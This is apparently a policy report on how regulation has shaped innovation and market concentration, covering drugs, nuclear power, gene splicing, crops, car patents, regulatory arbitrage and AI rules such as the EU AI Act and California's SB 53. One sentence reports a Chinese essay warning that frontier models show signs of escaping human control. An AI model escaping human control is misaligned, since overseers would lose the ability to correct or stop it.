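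Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 each year between 1963 and 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many would have been introduced without the 1962 law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The equation predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

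The equation rests on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman uses the equation to attribute that earlier drop to changes in the market, but a comparison with Britain offers a check that doesn't depend on it. For every 100 new drugs introduced in Britain, companies introduced 113 in the United States in 1960–61 and 52 in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 per cent. The equation gives a loss of 66 per cent in those later years. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the damage, because British companies also sold in America and would abandon a drug that wasn't worth testing to American standards.

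Drug research was also becoming less productive for other reasons. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, and a single law can't explain a decline that long. The amendments probably caused most, but not all, of the sudden fall in the 1960s.

### Whether the missing drugs worked

A law that requires proof of efficacy should keep some drugs off the market, so it matters how many of them would have helped patients. Peltzman compared expert assessments of drugs introduced before and after the law. California and Illinois kept lists of drugs they would pay for under public assistance, and drugs introduced after the law were no more likely to appear on them than earlier ones. The American Medical Association's evaluations were more favorable to the law.

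| | Introduced 1960–62 | Introduced 1964–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs evaluated | 80 | 94 |
| Ineffective or unproven | 8 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Worse than another drug, or no better than a cheaper one | 8 (10%) | 7 (7%) |
| Effective | 64 (80%) | 85 (90%) |

Peltzman gave this difference little weight because one that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, it implies that the law kept out roughly 18 useful drugs and seven poor ones a year. The 41 new drugs expected each year without the law would have included about 33 effective ones and eight poor ones. The 16 that appeared each year under the law included between 14 and 15 effective ones and one or two poor ones.

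That calculation leaves out combinations of existing ingredients, which were far more common. Launches of combinations and copies fell from 298 a year to 94. The FDA also reviewed the products it had cleared before 1962 and by 1984 had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Many of these were combinations, so much of the law's benefit may lie in products Peltzman did not evaluate.

Peltzman estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines. He assumed that doctors would stop prescribing drugs they found useless, and sales of the pre-1962 drugs had generally held up. But many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. That makes sales a poor measure of whether a drug works, and it is why medicine relies on controlled trials.

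The law also seems to have influenced which drugs companies developed. The average important new drug entered a category with 1.8 per cent of all prescriptions before 1962 and 3.5 per cent afterwards, perhaps because companies needed bigger markets to cover the cost of testing. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that a growing share of innovation was concentrated in large multinational companies, and they named regulation as a major cause of the industry's higher costs and risks.

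More recently, Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015) that companies invest more in research on late-stage cancers than on early ones, for which a trial may have to run for many years to show that patients live longer. Blood cancers, for which the FDA has long accepted early signs such as blood counts as evidence that a drug works, attracted more research than their survival times would predict. The patent system is partly responsible for the preference for short trials, because patents usually start to run before trials do, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition.

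An approval requirement doesn't always mean years of delay. The FDA authorised Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The agency required a trial with more than 40,000 volunteers and reviewed the results in three weeks. Few drugs could be approved this quickly, because governments paid for factories in advance and the disease was spreading so fast that the trial produced results within months.

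### Why American nuclear plants became so expensive

American nuclear plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* Construction costs rose about tenfold after adjusting for inflation. Over these years, federal regulators added many requirements, especially after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

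American nuclear plants did not get cheaper as the industry gained experience. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied 107 plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. In three of the four most widely built designs, the first plant was the cheapest. For one common design, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation may have caused some of this increase, because a new rule can force engineers to redraw plans and workers to redo finished work.

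Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled why the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that holds in radioactive material during an accident, had risen. They attributed roughly 30 per cent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site, and another 30 per cent to research and development, including design changes. The remaining 40 per cent or so came from workers becoming less productive for other reasons.

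The 30 per cent for safety interference is a rough figure and may understate the effect of regulation. Several causes slowed the work at once, so Eash-Gates and colleagues had to judge how much each contributed, and they counted some of the effect of stricter federal quality standards as research and development. The model's direct costs for the building are also only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost. After 1987 the largest cause was a steel shell five times as thick, which Westinghouse needed for a reactor that could cool itself in an emergency with less help from its operators. The company wanted a safer and simpler design, and it is hard to say how much regulation prompted this.

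Bad management contributed. According to one set of interviews, construction workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules. Even the Cato Institute, a frequent critic of regulation, blames recent overruns in America and Europe on a mix of regulation, design choices and mismanagement.

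Demand for reactors was also falling. Utilities had ordered them expecting electricity use to keep growing by about 7 per cent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, point out that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Regulators were already adding requirements by then, so regulation may have contributed to the early cancellations, but the accident did not start the decline.

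Delay became very expensive once interest rates rose. Suppose a nuclear plant needs $1 billion of labour and materials, spread evenly over construction, and the utility borrows at 10 per cent. Interest brings the total to about $1.2 billion if the work takes four years, and about $2.1 billion if it takes 14. Most studies compare "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, so they miss much of the cost of rules that delay construction.

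### South Korea, France and China

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all reactors built worldwide. Their Breakthrough Institute summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes the United States as an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in most other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. South Korea began by importing large foreign reactors, and one utility there designs, builds, owns and runs every plant. Costs also varied widely within the United States. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, while other plants under the same federal regulator took more than twice as long.

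Koomey and colleagues object that the Korean figures come from the utility and that nobody has audited them independently. South Korea is the only country in the data where costs clearly fell after the early years. Koomey and colleagues add that the French figures omit interest and €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Including both would raise the total from €73 billion to €106 billion.

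France's experience suggests that regulation alone doesn't explain rising nuclear costs. Its reactor costs at least doubled even though a single state-owned utility built the reactors in long series. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) attributes the increase to larger and more complex reactors and to France's decision to replace a proven American design with a national one. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, even though adoption of advanced safety features sped up after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Liu and colleagues credit stable rules, domestic suppliers and cheap state finance. The Chinese data come from public sources of uneven quality, but they suggest that a government can tighten safety requirements without driving up costs if it doesn't keep changing them during construction.

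Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the increase in American reactor costs, though less than all the other causes together. It did little to concentrate the market. South Korea and China kept costs down with very few builders, while American ownership was spread over dozens of utilities. Many utilities that gave up on reactors burned coal instead, which kills far more people per unit of electricity. Strict rules on one technology can push buyers towards a more harmful one with weaker rules.

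### Asilomar and the insulin race

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to splice a gene from one organism into bacteria, which would copy it. Biologists discussed the technique's dangers and promise at a conference that summer. *The DNA Dilemma*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that the conference's chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, and they did.

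In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most genetic engineering work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly later described their release as the end of a two-year moratorium. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory safety, from P1, which was close to ordinary practice, to P4, which required something like a military germ-warfare laboratory.

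Related methods advanced quickly during the pause. Scott Stern's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995) describes how scientists learned to read DNA about ten times faster and how an MIT team built an artificial gene from chemicals. The moratorium probably did little to steer scientists toward these methods, since the artificial gene took nine years to build and most of that work came before 1974.

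At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and three groups were trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third was Genentech, a small company that Boyer, who also worked at UCSF, had co-founded. It worked with scientists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles.

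The university teams worked with natural genes, and the guidelines required the strictest precautions for human ones. Genentech's partners instead assembled the insulin gene from chemicals. Because this synthetic DNA had never been inside a human cell, they could work in an ordinary laboratory.

The rules delayed the universities. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of gene splicing, including at Harvard, for several months from July 1976. In 1977 UCSF scientists discovered that they had put the rat insulin gene into a carrier molecule to which the NIH had not given final approval, and they had to repeat the work. In September 1978, the month after Genentech succeeded, Gilbert's team took its human DNA to a British military laboratory because it needed P4 conditions, but contamination with rat DNA ruined the experiment. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* also says that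 heavier legal restrictions hampered Harvard.

Stern instead attributes Genentech's win to its focus on making a product, without which it would have gone bankrupt, while the university laboratories also had to train students and answer scientific questions. It also helped that insulin is small enough for chemists of the 1970s to build its gene by hand. The NIH guidelines did not legally bind companies that took no federal money, though Genentech said it followed them. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported questions about whether scientists in the race were taking shortcuts.

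The guidelines probably affected who first made human insulin more than when patients got it. The market did not become more competitive. According to Genentech's *Cloning Insulin*, Eli Lilly was already the main American producer and had signed contracts with competing teams, so it was well placed whichever team won.

### Engineered crops and the seed companies

Engineered crops faced more lasting controls than engineered bacteria because farmers plant them outdoors and people eat them. In the United States, up to three federal agencies review a new crop, and a company whose customers export their harvest also needs approval from importers such as China and the European Union. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall, working for the industry group CropLife International, estimated that bringing a new engineered trait to market took 13 years and cost $136 million, including about $35 million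 for regulatory tests and registration. In 2007 Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues had estimated regulatory costs of only $6 million to $15 million for common types of engineered maize, so the figure depends heavily on what one counts.

A company can recover such costs on a crop that covers tens of millions of acres, but often not on a minor crop. Most engineered crops are soybeans, maize, cotton or rapeseed that resist insects or tolerate weedkiller. University and government scientists won approval for a virus-resistant papaya in the 1990s, which rescued Hawaii's growers, but few public laboratories have repeated their success.

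Over the same period the seed market became more concentrated. The four largest companies' share of world sales rose from 21 per cent in 1994 to 54 per cent in 2009, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Dow and DuPont then merged, ChemChina bought Syngenta, and Bayer bought Monsanto.

Patents may explain the mergers among seed companies as much as approval costs do. The Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms in 1980, and the patent office extended them to ordinary seed crops in 1985. A company that wanted to put a useful trait into good seed might then need permission from several competitors, and buying those competitors was often easier. The inventors of Golden Rice, which supplies vitamin A, found that their work involved around 70 patents. Vegetable seed companies also merged, although engineered vegetables are rare, so approval costs can't have been the only cause.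 Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of patents and approval costs, because both applied to the same crops in the same years.

### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

A government can also change what companies invent without approving or refusing anything. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) examined how fuel prices, which vary between countries largely because of tax, affected car patents from 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. It classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. The fuel prices each inventor faced depended on where it had sought patents before 1986, so a company that had patented mostly in Germany faced different prices from one that had patented mostly in the United States.

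A 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. Out of every 1,000 patents in the data, about 263 were clean and 737 dirty, so the estimates imply a change to roughly 288 clean and 698 dirty, or 986 in total. Research shifted noticeably towards clean technology, but its total amount hardly changed. Companies that had already done clean research were also more likely to do more of it, so a temporary push could have lasting effects.

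Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect from emission standards. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, argue that earlier studies missed the effect because most standards at the time required no more than the average manufacturer was already doing. They measured how much a manufacturer had to improve each year before a new target took effect. If the average car emits 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and the limit will be 130 in six years, the measure is five grams a year. If the average is already 128, the measure is zero. Between 2000 and 2016, stricter standards by this measure strongly increased patents for electric and hydrogen vehicles but did not reduce patents for dirty technologies. Gessner, in *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, finds that stricter standards also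 led existing parts suppliers to do more clean research.

These results support the claim that governments can steer an industry, but they are weaker evidence about approval rules. A fuel tax rewards every improvement in efficiency, and a fleet standard lets a manufacturer offset a dirty model with a clean one. Under an approval rule, a company gains nothing by making a product safer than the authority requires, and it can't sell the product until it is approved.

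### Why some rules loosened and others grew

The NIH relaxed its gene-splicing guidelines within a few years. In his memoir, Donald Fredrickson, then the agency's director, dates their revision to 1976–78 and their winding down to 1979–81. The agency had tested one of the main fears by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected. The NIH could also rewrite its guidelines without a vote in Congress, which debated a law in 1977 but never passed one.

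Nuclear regulators can't test a serious accident in this way, and reactors must run for a very long time before a good safety record proves much. The American target is less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers relying on the record alone would need about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident to be 95 per cent confident that reactors meet the target. That would take a fleet of 100 reactors 300 years. But a single accident gives regulators an immediate reason to add requirements. Congress and the president told the regulator to speed up licensing in 2024 and 2025 mainly in response to demand for electricity.

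Drug regulation has loosened in places. In 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, provided that companies finished their trials later. But the basic requirement to prove efficacy remains. The resulting trials provide little evidence on whether the requirement's benefits outweigh its harms, because they test individual drugs and don't measure how many others companies never tried to develop.

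Good evidence of safety doesn't guarantee lighter rules. In 2016 the US National Academies found no sign that engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Yet regulatory costs rose from $35 million per trait in an earlier industry survey to $43 million in the 2022 survey. Many consumers still distrusted the crops, and a company that wants to sell seed to exporting farmers needs approval from every major importing country, so it must still meet the other countries' requirements if one government relaxes its own.

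## Moving research and companies to places with weaker rules

A seed company gains little by moving to a country with weaker rules, because it still needs approval wherever its customers sell their harvest. In other fields, companies and scientists can escape a rule by moving all their work, or just the part the rule covers, which is called regulatory arbitrage. If this were easy in AI, a strict national law could drive developers out of a country without making the technology any safer.

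### What moves and what it costs

| What moves | What makes it cheap | What makes it costly |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Registering elsewhere takes only lawyers and paperwork | It achieves nothing if the rule depends on where customers or staff are |
| Customer | A flight or a download may be enough | Travel costs money, and home courts may offer no help if something goes wrong |
| Research | A foreign partner may already have a laboratory | Skilled teams and equipment are hard to rebuild |
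| Computing | Developers can rent distant data centres over the internet | Chips may need an export licence, and large sites need a lot of electricity |
| Whole company | A small software firm owns little that is hard to move | Staff, investors and suppliers may refuse to follow |

Start-ups that raised money by selling digital tokens could move easily. In July 2017 the US securities regulator warned that some of these sales fell under its rules. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) points out that buyers anywhere could take part in a sale, so a seller could shift to Europe at little cost. A frontier AI company can't move as easily because it has thousands of employees and depends on large data centres, but it can move part of its computing or hold a product back from one market.

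### Medical treatments across borders

John Zhang's team at a New York fertility clinic completed a procedure in Mexico that the FDA had not approved. The patient was a Jordanian woman who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a disease that affects the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. The team transferred the chromosomes from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. They created the embryo in New York and sent it to Mexico, where doctors placed it in her womb. Zhang said that Mexico had no rules on the procedure. In December 2015, during the pregnancy, Congress barred the FDA from considering applications to use the technique. The woman gave birth to a boy in April 2016, and in August 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

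Britain had legalised the technique in 2015 and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. Its regulator confirmed the first births in 2023, seven years after Zhang's. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight healthy babies, whose development it is following. The parents of the boy conceived through Mexico declined long-term testing, so doctors learned much less from his case.

Patients also travel for unproven stem cell treatments. After a stroke, one American went to clinics in China, Argentina and Mexico and spent about $300,000. In 2016 his doctors in Boston reported that another person's cells were growing in a mass on his spine. But Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler counted 351 American businesses selling stem cell treatments at 570 clinics that same year, most of them without FDA approval. Patients have less reason to go abroad if their own government doesn't enforce its rules.

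Companies that want to edit embryos are looking for permissive countries too. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with $30 million in funding, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Another American start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has discussed working in Honduras. Neither company had announced a pregnancy when these reports appeared.

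In all these cases, only a small part of the work has to cross a border, which also helped American scientists study restricted stem cells with foreign partners. An embryo fits in a flask, and a clinic needs only a few specialists. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a developer can't do it in a borrowed laboratory without being noticed.

### How governments and companies respond to each other

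*AI regulation* (2025), an article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, treats regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce the rule more strictly, perhaps by applying it to conduct abroad. A company can also leave the market, as Google did in China when it refused to keep censoring search results.

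Suppose a company earns $3 billion a year in a market where compliance would cost $200 million. If it expects a 10 per cent chance of a $1.5 billion fine for ignoring the rule, evasion costs it $150 million on average, so it evades. If the chance rises to 20 per cent, evasion costs $300 million and the company complies. It would leave only if both options cost more than the $3 billion it earns there. A threat to leave is therefore more believable in a small market than in a large one.

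With many governments and companies, Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes:

- Countries keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage, while companies continue to work across borders.
- Governments harmonise their rules through treaties or by recognising each other's decisions.
- One large market's rules become the world standard, which is the Brussels effect.
- Countries insist on fully separate systems, and companies must build a different product for each or abandon some markets.

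If governments tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit them, but if each government strictly enforces its own rules, companies lose the savings from selling one product everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries try to stay independent in areas such as computing power and training data but cooperate when they benefit from it.

They also suggest that President Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 could encourage companies to move operations to the United States. This is hard to test because most frontier developers were already there. The American government was also less permissive than the order implied when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

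### Whether Europe's AI rules spread

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung examined whether companies would follow the EU's planned AI rules outside Europe. They identified five conditions that make this more likely:

1. The EU market is large, and multinational companies supply much of it.
2. The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' in at least some respects.
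3. The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them.
4. Customers inside and outside Europe keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or slightly worse.
5. Making separate versions costs more than selling the compliant version everywhere.

The fifth condition compares the cost of making a separate European version with the sales lost by selling that version worldwide. If a separate version would cost $500 million and selling the European version everywhere would lose $100 million in sales elsewhere, the company should sell one version. It should sell two if it can create the European version for $20 million by switching off a feature.

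Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect was particularly likely for AI in medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They thought it might also occur for general-purpose models if developers had to make fundamental changes early in training. They also expected some governments to copy the law. They thought China was more likely to do so than the US federal government, but that California might.

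Few governments have copied the AI Act so far. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Peru had passed two laws that echo the EU's, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. South Korea's AI law borrows the EU's language about risk but requires no outside audit, and its maximum fine is about €21,000, compared with up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches of the EU law. Bologa says few countries have copied the AI Act because it is complex and has high initial costs. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that many governments now want their own AI models and data centres, and that the United States and China treat AI as a contest.

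Europe has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Siegmann and Anderljung most expected the Brussels effect for these systems, so their main prediction remains untested. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned that such a delay would weaken Europe's credibility as a model for others.

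*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence on what companies do voluntarily. It found that AI companies' privacy policies still use the terms of the EU's privacy law, but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces" in them. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the Act. This is good evidence that the privacy law spread, but weaker evidence that the AI Act did not. The Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly concern documentation, copyright and safety testing, which a company would describe outside its privacy policy.

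The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that global companies may still find it safer to follow the AI Act everywhere than to run separate systems. That is plausible for safety tests, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe has no reason to repeat the work for America, but less so for consumer features, which a company can launch later in Europe.

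### Products that reached Europe late or never

The best count of delayed AI releases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7 per cent. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. Regulation appeared to be the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets.

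Privacy law caused most of the delays, particularly where companies had trained models on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but regulators could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Britain and the EU have similar privacy laws, and GovAI attributes the difference in delays between them to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to AI. The FDA likewise approved medical devices sooner where it had published guidelines.

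GovAI relied on public sources to identify causes, and companies may prefer to blame regulators. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of slowing launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI also counted a short delay the same as a permanent absence. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, Europeans waited 71 days for the web version, but European developers could build products with it immediately.

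Most delays have been temporary. Fortune (2025) called OpenAI's video generator Sora the "latest casualty" of European rules in January 2025, but OpenAI launched it there at the end of February. GovAI found no public releases delayed or withheld from Europe in the first five months of 2026. The most serious recent loss of access came when the American export controls of June led Anthropic to withdraw its top models. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), the EU waited three months for that model.

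### Threats to leave and actual moves

Companies have threatened to leave far more often than they have left.

| Date | Announcement or threat | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman says OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it can't comply with the AI Act | He withdraws the threat within days, and OpenAI later opens offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich |
| July 2024 | Meta says it will withhold models that handle images from the EU | Its licence for the next such models excludes European companies and residents |
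| August 2024 | OpenAI warns that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California | The governor vetoes the bill, so nobody learns whether they would have gone |
| September 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI executives have discussed leaving California over scrutiny of its restructuring | OpenAI denies having such plans and stays |

Leaving California would not have helped OpenAI much with SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, pointed out that it covered any developer doing business in the state, so a company could avoid it only by giving up its Californian customers. New York's RAISE Act likewise covers models that operate in the state, wherever the developer is based.

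No frontier developer has publicly attributed a move out of California to SB 53. Elon Musk moved the headquarters of SpaceX, which has since absorbed his AI company, from California to Texas, but when he announced the move in July 2024, he blamed a law about schools and gender identity. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

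A company with political influence may be able to get a rule weakened instead of moving to avoid it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. A threat to relocate can help such lobbying even if the company doesn't intend to move. Legislators should therefore give the threat little weight unless the company explains how moving would free it from the rule.

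### Data centres in the Gulf and in Asia

Computing has moved more than companies have. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. OpenAI and its partners planned to use one gigawatt of that, with the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the campus's planned total, due in 2026.

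This is doubtful evidence of regulatory arbitrage. The Gulf offers cheap energy, quick permits and a lot of state money, and the United States had no federal AI safety law to escape. American rules also still applied to chips sent there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

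Chinese developers have better reasons to use foreign computers. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model on rented servers with Nvidia chips. American export rules barred their company from buying those chips for use in China, but generally did not cover renting them in a third country. The company moved only its computing abroad, while its customers and most of its staff stayed in China.

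### Whether American rules would hand the lead to China

Opponents of American AI rules often argue that China would take the lead because American companies would slow down while Chinese ones would not. This isn't strictly an arbitrage argument, since few expect companies like OpenAI to move to China.

The size of the effect depends on what the rule delays. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers, and both would otherwise progress at the same speed. A review that holds back every American release by three months cuts the lead in public models to five months and keeps it there. A rule that slows American research by a quarter removes three months of the lead every year, so China catches up in two years and eight months. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long moratorium than against a fixed review, and it hardly applies to a requirement to publish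 a safety framework.

Even the second calculation may exaggerate, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for training. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. They might still catch up and then overtake American companies, but how soon would depend partly on limits on the chips they can get.

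The argument also depends on China not regulating its own developers. Siegmann and Anderljung noted in 2022 that China was regulating recommendation algorithms earlier and more strictly than the EU was likely to. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and training data, and many need a security assessment before launch. These requirements are stricter than American state laws at the point of release. But they exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, and they focus more on political content than on dangerous abilities. They could therefore delay a chatbot's release without slowing the training of the next model.

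Chinese officials are discussing the dangers of frontier AI more openly. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. That month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards. Mok thinks China also used its 2025 plan for global AI governance to seek a leading role, so its statements may serve national interests as well as safety. These statements make an agreement more plausible, but they don't show that China would slow down if the United States did.

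The China argument is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone can download Chinese ones, and American companies already build products on them. If American law prevented developers from publishing weights, start-ups that wanted an open model would probably choose a Chinese one. The United States would then lose influence over the technology without preventing its use.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

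A government can give companies less reason to move abroad by regulating all those that sell in its market, wherever they are based. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that the AI Act covers providers outside the EU if their systems' results affect people there. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. This approach works only if companies want to sell in the market. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) acknowledge that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets.

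Models that nobody sells are also difficult to regulate. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may cover models a company keeps for internal use. But the Commission would struggle to inspect a model in a Californian laboratory if the company had no plans to release it in Europe.

Controls on chips affect developers wherever they sell their products, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Developers can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting access to them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The controls also give the countries that impose them power over everyone else, which those countries may use for commercial advantage instead of safety.

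Mutual recognition would let a developer pass one trusted assessment and sell in many countries. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* proposes this, along with "governance passports" that record how a company trained and tested each model. But developers will look for the easiest assessor. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies this risk even inside the EU, where each country sets up its own scheme for testing AI under supervision and some may be more lenient than others. Countries would need to check one another's assessors and be willing to withdraw recognition, even though withdrawing it can cause diplomatic trouble.

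A treaty would remove the incentive to move if every country with the necessary chips and skills joined and obeyed it. A country that stayed out could attract developers restricted elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues note that countries did align their approaches to reviewing large mergers, because any one authority could block an entire deal. They add that even this cooperation is breaking down as governments put national industries first. AI's military uses make agreement even harder.

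### Who can afford to move

Regulatory arbitrage can spread a technology to new places while leaving the same organisations in charge. The Abu Dhabi campus puts computing power in another country, but OpenAI still decides how to train its models and the American government decides who receives the chips. Research might become slightly less concentrated if local scientists gained access to the machines, but decision-making power would hardly change.

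United Nations University argues that differing national rules favour large companies, which can pay lawyers to deal with dozens of sets of rules. Large companies may also be more likely to move, depending on the kind of cost a rule imposes. Suppose moving research abroad costs any developer $20 million, and complying with a rule costs 2 per cent of research spending. A company that spends $2 billion a year on research would save $40 million a year by moving and recover the cost of the move in six months. A company that spends $20 million a year would save $400,000 a year and need 50 years.

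If the rule instead costs every developer $10 million a year, both would recover the cost of moving in two years. The small company has more reason to go, since complying would take half its budget, but it may not be able to raise the $20 million. It might then close or sell to a larger competitor, which would increase market concentration. A start-up with a few programmers and no data centre could move for much less. Moving is therefore most likely to help small developers that adapt existing models and the largest companies that train their own, while those in between have more to move than they can afford.

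## What AI rules have done to developers so far

Rules written for frontier AI are so new that hardly anyone has measured their effects. California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models for four months. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 is the only case with a usable comparison group, and it restricted the use of one product for four weeks. The other evidence shows what developers did under a rule but doesn't establish that the rule caused it.

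### How concentrated the industry already was

In the first quarter of 2026, investors put about $300 billion into start-ups worldwide, according to the data company Crunchbase. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) received about $172 billion of it, or 57 per cent.

Companies' share of computing power had also grown. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in their dataset in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing, but a change that large suggests research has become more concentrated. A university team can't test its ideas at the scale frontier developers do.

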